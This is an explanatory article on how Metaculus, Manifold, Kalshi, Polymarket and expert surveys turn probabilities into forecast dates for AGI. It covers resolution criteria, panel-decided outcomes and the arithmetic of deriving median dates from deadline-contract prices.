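# Dating transformative technology: how markets and surveys produce forecast dates, and how accurate those dates have been

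## What a forecast date means and where such dates come from

A forecast date is an estimate of when a technology that does not yet exist, or does not yet work well enough, will arrive. It might be for the first machine that can do any office job or the first fusion plant that sells electricity. Individual experts have long offered such dates. Others come from groups, such as traders in a betting market, volunteers on a forecasting website or researchers who answer a survey. An organisation collects the group's probabilities and combines them into one year, which is usually the only part of the forecast that people repeat.

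One example comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. Barnett (2020) posted a question there that is still open: *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In mid-October 2025 the site's forecast was October 2033. At some point between mid-May and late October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with a range of 26 March 2028 to October 2036, and about 1,900 people had contributed. Some time after 10 November 2026 it was 15 April 2030.

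### The curve behind the date

Probably none of those 1,900 people singled out 8 November. Metaculus has each forecaster spread probability across possible dates, with more on the years that seem likely. It then combines the answers into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Adding up that probability from the earliest date onwards produces a cumulative probability curve, which gives the probability that the milestone (the event being forecast) has happened by each date.

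The median date is the date at which this curve reaches 50%, and the quartile range runs from the date at which it reaches 25% to the date at which it reaches 75%. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave roughly a 25% chance of general AI by late March 2028, a 50% chance by November 2030, and a 25% chance that it would still not exist in October 2036. Readers who take the quartile range for the limits of what is plausible can easily overlook that half of the probability lies outside it.

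The date is precise to the day only because of how it is calculated. The curve rises by about 9.5 percentage points a year between the lower quartile and the median, and by about 4 between the median and the upper quartile. If every forecaster lowered their probability by one percentage point, the median date would move roughly one to three months later.

A small invented curve shows the remaining part. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds these views about a robot that can rewire a house unaided:

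| By the end of | Probability that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2033 | 40% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2040 | 60% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The median date is the end of 2036, and the quartile range runs from 2030 to 2050. The curve stops at 80% in 2100, the question's last date. The remaining 20% is the never share, the probability that the milestone happens after that date or not at all.

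The never share can move the median a good deal. If we ask the same forecaster when the robot will arrive *if it arrives by 2100*, we divide every probability in the table by 0.8. The median is then the date when the original curve reaches 40%, at the end of 2033, and the upper quartile drops from 2050 to 2040, though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. If the never share were above 50%, the original forecast would have no median date, but the "if it arrives" question would still produce one.

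In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80% and 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 for the year. Because the year is conditional on AGI arriving, the experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, and a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057 or 2058. These calculations treat the median answers as if one person had given them all, which is only roughly right. The correction hardly matters on Metaculus, where the forecast in early 2025 gave a 1.7% probability to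 "never", which included any date after 25 December 2199.

Some sources report an average rather than a median. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question displays an "expected" year, which was 2036 on one undated reading. A few very distant years can pull an average well past the median. In the older survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom asked for the year at which human-level machine intelligence becomes 50% likely, and let people pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Across all respondents, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

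### Who supplies the probabilities, and what they gain from being right

Anyone can register on Metaculus, and its forecasters are people who enjoy forecasting or care enough about a topic to do it unpaid. OddsReference (2026), a guide to prediction markets, puts their number at over 20,000. Good forecasters earn scores, medals and places on a leaderboard, but they can win cash only in certain tournaments. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how the scoring rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to gain 28 points by entering 80% or 21 by entering 90%, but to lose 34 by entering 99%.

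Metaculus forecasts of distant dates have two weaknesses. First, forecasters are scored only when the outcome is known. The general-AI question can stay open until December 2199, and a forecaster who predicts 2060 has a third of a century to wait. Second, the forecasts are not independent. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't influence the rest, but after that everyone can see it, so 1,900 forecasts carry rather less information than 1,900 separate opinions would.

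Manifold is a market that runs on play money and offers newcomers 1,000 units of its currency. Users do not need to state a probability. They buy shares in an outcome if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high, and the price of a yes-or-no share serves as the group's probability. A confident trader with a large balance therefore moves the price more than a hesitant one with little left. Winners gain more play money and some standing among the other users.

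Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets where traders risk their own capital, according to OddsReference. For a technology, they typically offer a deadline contract, which pays $1 if the milestone happens before a stated date and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the event a 60% chance and can buy at 45 cents expects to make 15 cents per contract from someone with worse judgment. That is a strong incentive when the contract settles in a few months, but a weaker one when the money is tied up for ten years. A deadline contract also gives a probability for only one date, so getting a median date takes several contracts with different deadlines and some arithmetic.

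In an expert survey, the organiser chooses whom to ask. The largest such survey on AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In October 2023, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 (15%) yielded a response. Each person asked about a milestone gave three points on a curve showing the cumulative probability of reaching it over time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047.

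The respondents got $50 or a donation to charity for taking part, whatever they answered. In a pilot, the payment clearly raised the response rate. It didn't reward accuracy, and because the results were anonymous, the respondents' reputations weren't at stake either. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. But the respondents have inside knowledge of the technology, which a volunteer on a website may or may not have.

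The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fix the incentive with its panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who answer a new set of questions roughly once a month. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90.

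Prizes depend on known outcomes, so the panel mixes questions about 2030 or 2040 with questions that can be settled within months. When no official statistic will settle a question, as with the AGI question above, the panel later decides the answer itself. This is workable, but it means forecasters are partly predicting what their colleagues will say.

Expert surveys, like forecasting websites, include only people who choose to answer. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. Giving those respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

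### Scoring probabilities, and then dates

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score: the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take five invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 60% | no | 0.36 |
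| 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 10% | no | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.102. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Murphy and colleagues use this score for their yes-or-no questions because, like the Metaculus rule, it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. Five forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, and calibration alone is not enough. Someone who had answered 40% to all five questions would have been perfectly calibrated, since two of the five events happened, but would have scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

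Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. In a later review, the score on AI questions was 0.207. Critics had called the AI forecasts close to chance, and Metaculus reasonably objected that 0.207 is not akin to a coin flip. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 71% or 29% would score about 0.207, so such forecasts contain some information. The same kind of forecaster would score about 0.108 by only ever saying 88% or 12%. The AI score may be worse partly because the AI questions were harder.

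A median date is awkward to score. Taken alone, "8 November 2030" is a single forecast giving a 50% chance that general AI will exist by that day. The squared gap between that probability and the outcome is 0.25 whether general AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. Even an arrival in 2045 would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates after October 2036. Strong evidence against a single forecast would require an outcome far out in either tail of the curve, at a date by which the forecasters thought general AI would almost certainly exist or almost certainly not exist yet.

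Median dates are easier to test as a group than one at a time. If they are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their median dates, and about half should fall inside their quartile ranges. With five independent milestones, four or more will arrive before their medians 19% of the time by luck alone, so that result would prove nothing. With twenty, fifteen or more will do so only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good reason to think the forecasters had been placing their dates too late.

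The fair way to run this test is to take every question whose median date has passed, including those where nothing has happened yet, and count how many of the events had occurred by their median dates. Counting only the milestones that have already happened makes events look earlier than forecast. If someone did this in 2026 with a list of milestones whose medians ran from 2022 to 2040, they could find that most came early, because a milestone with a median of 2035 would be counted only if it had come early.

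Independent milestones are harder to find. Milestones in one field tend to move together, because one better method or a sudden rise in spending can bring a dozen of them forward at once. Twenty median forecasts for AI milestones that all proved too late may therefore provide little more evidence than three or four unrelated ones would.

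## Defining the milestone before dating it

Published answers to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive include dates from 2023 to 2050. Andy Matuschak, a software designer, called GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* opens with this exchange. Metaculus forecasters expect "general AI" in about 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050.

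This spread comes partly from disagreement about how fast AI is improving and partly from people using the same name for different events. In one survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, respectively.

Forecasters who compete for scores or money need more than a name. Somebody has to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether and when the milestone counts as having happened. Much shortened, these were the main rules for AGI in 2026 and the dates that went with them:

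| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a maths exam, and explores an Atari game | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a harder Turing test, a knowledge test and a coding test, and builds a model car | 8 November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most of the panel agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than 5 times the human cost | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
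| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | None, only a price for each deadline |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | None, only a price for the deadline of 31 December 2026 |

The two Metaculus questions have largely the same forecasters, so the three-year gap between their dates probably comes mostly from differences in their rules. The panel's dates are harder to compare with these because the panel has different members and uses a different definition.

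### Capability or announcement

Kalshi's contract depends entirely on what OpenAI announces. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), from the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing that some traders see in a cryptocurrency wallet, omits the word "claim" from the title. Its rule still says that the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the only source for checking. Polymarket's rule is looser because it allows an official representative to make the announcement and a consensus of credible reporting to help establish it. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that tracks the contract, reproduces the wording.

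The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI as likely to come before 2036 as after it. Both forecasts could easily be right, because they are about different events. AGI built by Google would not trigger the Kalshi or Polymarket contract, and neither would AGI that OpenAI built but called something else.

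The chance of an announcement can also change while the technology stays the same. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to AGI, which gave both companies a reason to be careful with the word. By September 2026 those consequences no longer applied, so the companies had less reason to be careful.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI came close to announcing that it had reached AGI, without clearly doing so. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual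 concept".

A trader holding "yes" on Polymarket could argue that Brockman is clearly an official representative who was speaking at a company briefing, and that the press reported his words. A trader holding "no" could answer that he gave a personal opinion and passed up an invitation to make it official. The "no" case looks stronger, especially on Kalshi, where the company itself must make the announcement, but reasonable people could disagree.

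Polymarket leaves such disputes to a service called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else challenges it, and holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the challenges. ClearMarket's review of the contract's rules, *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, marks the contract down for relying on several sources without a rule for what happens when they disagree. If OpenAI denied making an announcement that most newspapers had reported, the voters would have to decide which source to believe.

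The Metaculus questions don't turn on the word "AGI", and both stayed open after Brockman's briefing.

### Bundles and their slowest part

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, avoided the argument over the word by listing tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. One system has to pass all four, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* gives in plain words:

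- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges talked to programs and people and tried to tell them apart
- a score of at least 90% on a Winograd Schema test, made up of multiple-choice questions that take some knowledge of the world
- a score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
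- all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen image alone and with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives the harder rules for "general AI" in full. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. It must average 90% on questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each. It must also be integrated enough to report on its progress while it builds the car, for example, rather than being a collection of specialised programs.

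A milestone that bundles several tests is reached only when the last one is passed. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four tests an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2027. If the tests are independent, the chance that a system has passed all four by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each test's median date therefore falls before the end of 2027, while the bundle's falls after it. If a single advance would let a system pass all four at once, the chance stays at 80%. AI tests fall between these two cases, so a bundle's median date is usually later than that of its hardest test.

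In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as met, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also says the game is keeping the question open, though the question seems "resolved in spirit". But Mollick counted results from three different models, and Anthony's rule requires a single model. A recent model could presumably repeat all three results, but it may not qualify, because the SAT rule also requires fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and data taken from much of the internet probably contains more.

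The Turing test may not be settled either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a pass against casual judges might not satisfy them. The prize itself can't settle the matter because nobody runs it any more. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened about two years after the last contest and was closed a month later as "ambiguous".

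For the Atari game, the obstacle may be that nobody has much reason to try. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in unfamiliar game-like environments. A model that learns new games so efficiently might well get through 24 rooms in 100 hours, but a laboratory gains little by proving it on a game from the 1980s. Forecasters who answer "September 2027" are probably predicting, in part, when somebody will bother to run the test.

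The remaining obstacles to "general AI" are probably the model car and the Turing test rather than the two written tests. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is much harder than answering an interview question. The model car task requires a robot with fine control of its hands. To pass the Turing test, a machine must pretend to be human for two hours in front of people who know what to look for and could ask it for something its maker forbids.

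Forecasts from late October 2025 suggest that people expected the car requirement to take longer to meet than the Turing test. The Metaculus forecast was May 2029 for a long adversarial Turing test alone and June 2033 for all the general-AI requirements together. Only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the full set, so the four-year gap is a rough guide.

### Feasible, demonstrated or on sale

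A technology can be feasible well before anyone demonstrates it, and demonstrated well before it becomes a product. Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, and they counted most of their narrower milestones as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The Atari test may already have been met by that standard.

The general-AI question on Metaculus can be resolved by a public test, a public demonstration, or a public "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system could pass. Failing those, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, which may be earlier than the vote.

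The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems, so AGI that a company kept for its own researchers would not qualify. It is unclear how the panel should treat a product that lacks some of its abilities because the company withheld them. For example, OpenAI reserved Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The institute also caps the system's running cost at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If a professional would charge $600 for a piece of work, the system may use up to $3,000 of computing. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, so its limit would be just under $600. The Metaculus rules contain no cost limit, so a million-dollar demonstration would qualify. A tighter limit can only make the date later, though perhaps not by much if running costs are falling quickly.

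Test conditions can matter as much as cost. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same test with two set-ups. With standard software that let the model carry forward its own notes, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. A forecast question that asked when a model would reach 90% without naming the set-up would have been ambiguous, because Astra passed that mark with only one of the two.

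Definitions of AGI that sound similar can differ greatly in difficulty. The institute's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. That covers hundreds of occupations, and a single one that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years. This may be one reason the experts' median is so late, even though the definition doesn't require robots. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a different event, a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations, and the footnote mentions neither the cost limit nor the panel's vote. Anyone who quotes 2050 with the footnote's definition is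 giving a date for an event the experts were not asked about.

### When a panel decides

The panel itself will settle the institute's AGI question by majority. This method, called intersubjective resolution, relies on the later opinion of a chosen group instead of a measurement.

The method resembles one used to score forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out that a tournament may contain questions that stay open for many years, which leaves its organisers with no outcomes to score. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* examines one remedy, which is to compare each person's forecast with those of their peers, usually with a group average. This gives a score immediately, while intersubjective resolution still requires a wait but guarantees that there will be something to score at the end.

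The price is that every answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(panel agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(panel agrees, given no AGI)

Someone might be 85% sure that AGI as defined will exist before 2100, and think a majority of the panel would have a 90% chance of recognising it if it existed and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it did not. Their answer should be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 80%, which is also the experts' median. Someone who trusts the panel more could give the same answer because they think AGI itself is 80% likely. The date can also shift, since a majority may take a year or two to agree that AGI exists. The panel is due to run only until 2028, so anyone forecasting its opinion in 2050 has to imagine who will be on it.

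In the panel's first published results, in November 2025, the institute misinterpreted the answers to a related question. Murphy and colleagues had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

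Readers on an online forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The same distinction applies to the panel's votes. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that the institute used. If the institute had scored absolute errors, the best answer would have been the median share, 15%. A forecaster who believes 20% can therefore properly answer 30% or 15%, depending on the scoring rule, and nobody can infer the belief from the answer without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to vote.

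A footnote in the report gave another version of the question, asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If its writers could mix up three questions, many respondents probably did too, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted it. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and the survey did not repeat the question after them. The least advanced scenario, "slow", already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panelist who expected AI to stall completely would still have had to predict votes for "slow" as the nearest match.

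By early December the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, that nobody could score the forecasts without a vote, and that this was one question among many. These points are fair, but they don't make the 23% a good measure of what experts believe about AI. One critic suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then separately for a forecast of the vote. That would take respondents more time, but it would separate their beliefs about AI from the prediction that can be scored.

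The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote.

### Testing a definition

A definition is easiest to judge by trying to break it, before looking at the date.

1. **Could two careful judges disagree?** Invent the most awkward case that might plausibly happen and apply the rule to it. Someone who had imagined an executive saying "personally, I think we've done it" would have seen the trouble with the OpenAI contracts in advance. The repair is to state who decides, which source prevails in a conflict and under what conditions a test counts. If nobody has done this, part of the forecast is a guess about the judge.

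2. **Could the rule be met without the thing that matters?** OpenAI could announce AGI for publicity. A system could also pass all four general-AI tests and still be poor at learning anything new. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, traders put the chance at 76% that whatever resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. A loophole of this kind makes the forecast date too early for someone who cares about the real thing.

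3. **Could the thing arrive without meeting the rule?** A rival could get there before OpenAI, the organisers of a prize could stop awarding it, or a capable model could go untested on an old video game. Here the forecast date will be too late. How much that matters depends on the reader: an accountancy firm can ignore the model Ferrari and should expect its own disruption sooner than the "general AI" date, whereas a car factory cannot.

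## Reading a date off prediction-market prices

Kalshi does not publish a forecast date for OpenAI's announcement of AGI, so anyone who wants one has to build a probability curve from the prices of contracts with different deadlines. A single price, such as the 11% to 15% that The Information reported, is consistent with a median date of 2029 or 2060.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect all the deadline contracts on one milestone, with prices from the same day. The resolution criteria must match apart from the deadline, so "OpenAI announces AGI" and "any company announces AGI" belong on different curves.
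2. For each contract, find the highest price that anyone is offering to pay (the bid) and the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell (the ask). Take the midpoint as the probability.
3. Check that no later deadline costs less than an earlier one. If one does, repair the series.
4. Plot the midpoints against their deadlines and join them up.
5. Read off the date at which the curve reaches 50%. If it never gets there, say so, and label any median beyond the last deadline as an extrapolation.

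### Finding the midpoint

Sites that copy Kalshi's prices often show one percentage per contract, which may be the ask, the midpoint or the price of the last trade. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, also shows the price of "no", and this is enough to work out the midpoint. The first three columns of this table are its figures for the OpenAI contracts from some time before mid-March 2026:

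| Deadline | Price of "yes" | Price of "no" | Bid for "yes" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16 cents | 85 cents | 15 cents | 15.5% |
| Before 2028 | 28 cents | 73 cents | 27 cents | 27.5% |
| Before 2030 | 48 cents | 57 cents | 43 cents | 45.5% |

The "yes" and "no" prices add up to slightly more than $1, as they should if both are asks. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so a trader who offers to sell "no" at 57 cents is in effect bidding 43 cents for "yes". The site gives 48% as the implied probability of an announcement before 2030, but that reflects only the 48 cents a buyer would pay for "yes", and a seller would get 43 cents.

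The midpoint between the bid and the ask is only a rough estimate, and it gets less reliable as the gap widens. If the bid is 5 cents and the ask is 60, the midpoint of 32.5 is almost uninformative, and it is better to leave that contract out of the curve.

### Reading the June 2026 prices

On 17 June 2026, sites that copy Kalshi's prices showed a 5% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, a 29% chance before 2028 and a 45% chance before 2030. The chance rises with each later deadline, as it should, so the figures need no correction.

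The lower quartile falls within the range of the contracts. The curve rises 24 percentage points during 2027, from 5% to 29%. If the rise is linear, the curve reaches 25% five-sixths of the way through the year, which puts the lower quartile at about 1 November 2027.

The last contract, which covers dates through the end of 2029, is priced at 45%, so the prices show only that the median is later than that. To get a median date, we have to assume something about the years after 2029.

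A common assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. This is the chance per year that the milestone happens, given that it has not happened yet. According to the June prices, there was a 71% chance that OpenAI would still not have made the announcement at the start of 2028, and a 55% chance at the start of 2030. The hazard rate over those two years is

ln(0.71 / 0.55) / 2 ≈ 0.128 a year,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm treats the hazard as acting continuously, and a rate of 0.128 amounts to a 12% chance in each full year. To reach the median, the 55% has to shrink to 50%, which takes

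ln(0.55 / 0.50) / 0.128 ≈ 0.75 years.

Three-quarters of a year after the start of 2030 is the end of September, so the extrapolated median is autumn 2030.

Extrapolating in a straight line gives a similar date. The curve rises 8 points a year in 2028 and 2029, and at that pace it would gain the remaining 5 points by mid-August 2030. But a straight line would also make the announcement certain by late 2036, which is implausible. A constant hazard avoids that problem, although it still assumes that OpenAI will eventually make the announcement.

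The hazard may well fall instead. If OpenAI has announced nothing by 2030, the likelier explanations include that AGI is harder to build than traders thought, or that the company has decided to avoid the word. Either would be a reason to expect less from 2031 than traders once expected from 2028. There may also be a never share. The median under several assumptions is:

| Assumption about the years after 2029 | Median date |
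|---|---|
| Hazard stays at its average for 2027 to 2029 (0.182) | early July 2030 |
| Straight line, 8 points a year | mid-August 2030 |
| Hazard stays at its 2028–2029 level (0.128) | end of September 2030 |
| Hazard drops to half that level and stays there | end of June 2031 |
| Hazard halves every year | end of December 2031 |
| Hazard falls by 60% every year | none: the curve levels off at 49.5% |
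| Never share of 20%, constant hazard for the rest | late October 2030 |
| Never share of 40%, constant hazard for the rest | February 2031 |
| Never share of 50% or more | none |

For the never-share rows, we divide the June probabilities by the share that remains, as with the house-wiring robot, and calculate a new hazard from the results. With a never share of 40%, the 29% and 45% become 48% and 75%, and the hazard for the remaining cases is 0.363 a year. This high rate largely offsets the never share at first, so the median moves by less than five months. As the never share approaches 50%, the median gets later quickly, and once the share reaches 50% there is no median date.

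The curve is so close to 50% at its last deadline that, under most of these assumptions, the median falls within about two years of that deadline. The upper quartile depends much more on the assumption. With a constant hazard it falls in March 2036, but with a hazard that halves every year, the curve levels off at about 52% and never reaches 75%. A fair summary of the June prices would give a 45% chance before 2030 and a median, if there is one, in 2030 or 2031, and would leave out the upper quartile.

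The same calculation on the earlier prices gives similar medians. Solflare showed the OpenAI contracts in early April 2026.

| Prices from | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Median at constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-March 2026 (midpoints) | 15.5% | 27.5% | 45.5% | early August 2030 |
| Early April 2026 | 15% | 26% | 44% | late October 2030 |
| 17 June 2026 | 5% | 29% | 45% | end of September 2030 |

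The oldest prices give a median of late March 2030 if we use the asks and late January 2031 if we use the bids. This ten-month range is much wider than the differences between the three medians, so we can't conclude from those differences that traders pushed the date back in spring and brought it forward in summer.

The change in the nearest contract is harder to dismiss. Its price fell from 15% to 5% between April and June, and the passing of time explains only part of the fall. With a constant hazard, a 15% chance in early April would have shrunk to about 11% by mid-June because fewer months were left. The probability of an announcement during 2027, which is the second price minus the first, rose from 11% to 24%. Traders may have moved their expectations from 2026 to 2027, but the 2027 figure includes the errors in both prices, so if each price is off by 2 points, the figure could be off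 by 4.

All these prices predate Brockman's September remarks about the AGI era. Estimating a current date requires fresh quotes for both "yes" and "no" from Kalshi's page.

### When a later deadline costs less

Kalshi also lists contracts on whether *any* company will announce AGI. On 8 June 2026, the contract for an announcement before 2030 stood at 72 cents and the contract for one before 2031 stood at 69 cents, both on very low volume. These prices cannot both be correct probabilities, because any announcement made before 2030 also comes before 2031.

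In principle, a trader can profit from these prices without having any opinion about AGI. Buying "yes" on the 2031 contract for 69 cents and "no" on the 2030 contract for 28 cents costs 97 cents in total.

| First announcement | "Yes" on before 2031 | "No" on before 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| During 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The pair costs 97 cents and pays at least $1, which guarantees a profit of at least 3 cents before fees. But the trader might have to wait until the start of 2030 to collect it, and 3 cents on 97 over three and a half years is less than 1% a year. It also isn't clear that anyone could have bought at those prices. A gap of 5 cents between bid and ask, like the one on the longest OpenAI contract, could eliminate the profit. So a small inversion can last for months even if many traders have noticed it.

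An inversion shows roughly how wrong the two prices must be in total. If the true probabilities were equal, the combined error would be 3 points. But the extra year probably adds some chance of an announcement, which would make the error larger. In late March, market prices implied about a 5% chance of an announcement during 2030. If that was right, the combined error in the June prices was 8 points.

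Low trading volume is the probable cause. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running election market. That research found that efficient pricing often depends on a small group of traders who correct the mistakes of the rest. A contract that hardly trades may have no such traders. Each deadline is also a separate market with its own orders, so a single purchase can move the price for one deadline without moving the price for the next.

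The usual fix is to adjust the prices so that the curve never falls. We replace the two out-of-order prices with their average, 70.5%. If that average were below the price for an earlier deadline, we would average all three, and continue this way until the series never fell. This method, called isotonic regression, gives the never-falling series with the smallest total squared change from the original prices. If one contract trades much more than the other, its price should have more weight. With three times the volume on the 2031 contract, for example, both prices would become 69.75%.

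Averaging makes the repaired stretch of the curve flat, so the June repair implies no chance of a first announcement during 2030. That zero is an artefact of the repair, and extrapolating it as a constant hazard would rule out a first announcement in any later year too. The forecast should either take the hazard from a longer stretch of the curve or stop at the last deadline.

An inversion does the most damage close to 50%. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* shows the same group of contracts on 28 March 2026:

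| Deadline | Price | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51% | 49.5% |
| Before July 2028 | 48% | 49.5% |
| Before 2029 | 56% | 56% |
| Before 2030 | 57% | 57% |
| Before 2031 | 62% | 62% |

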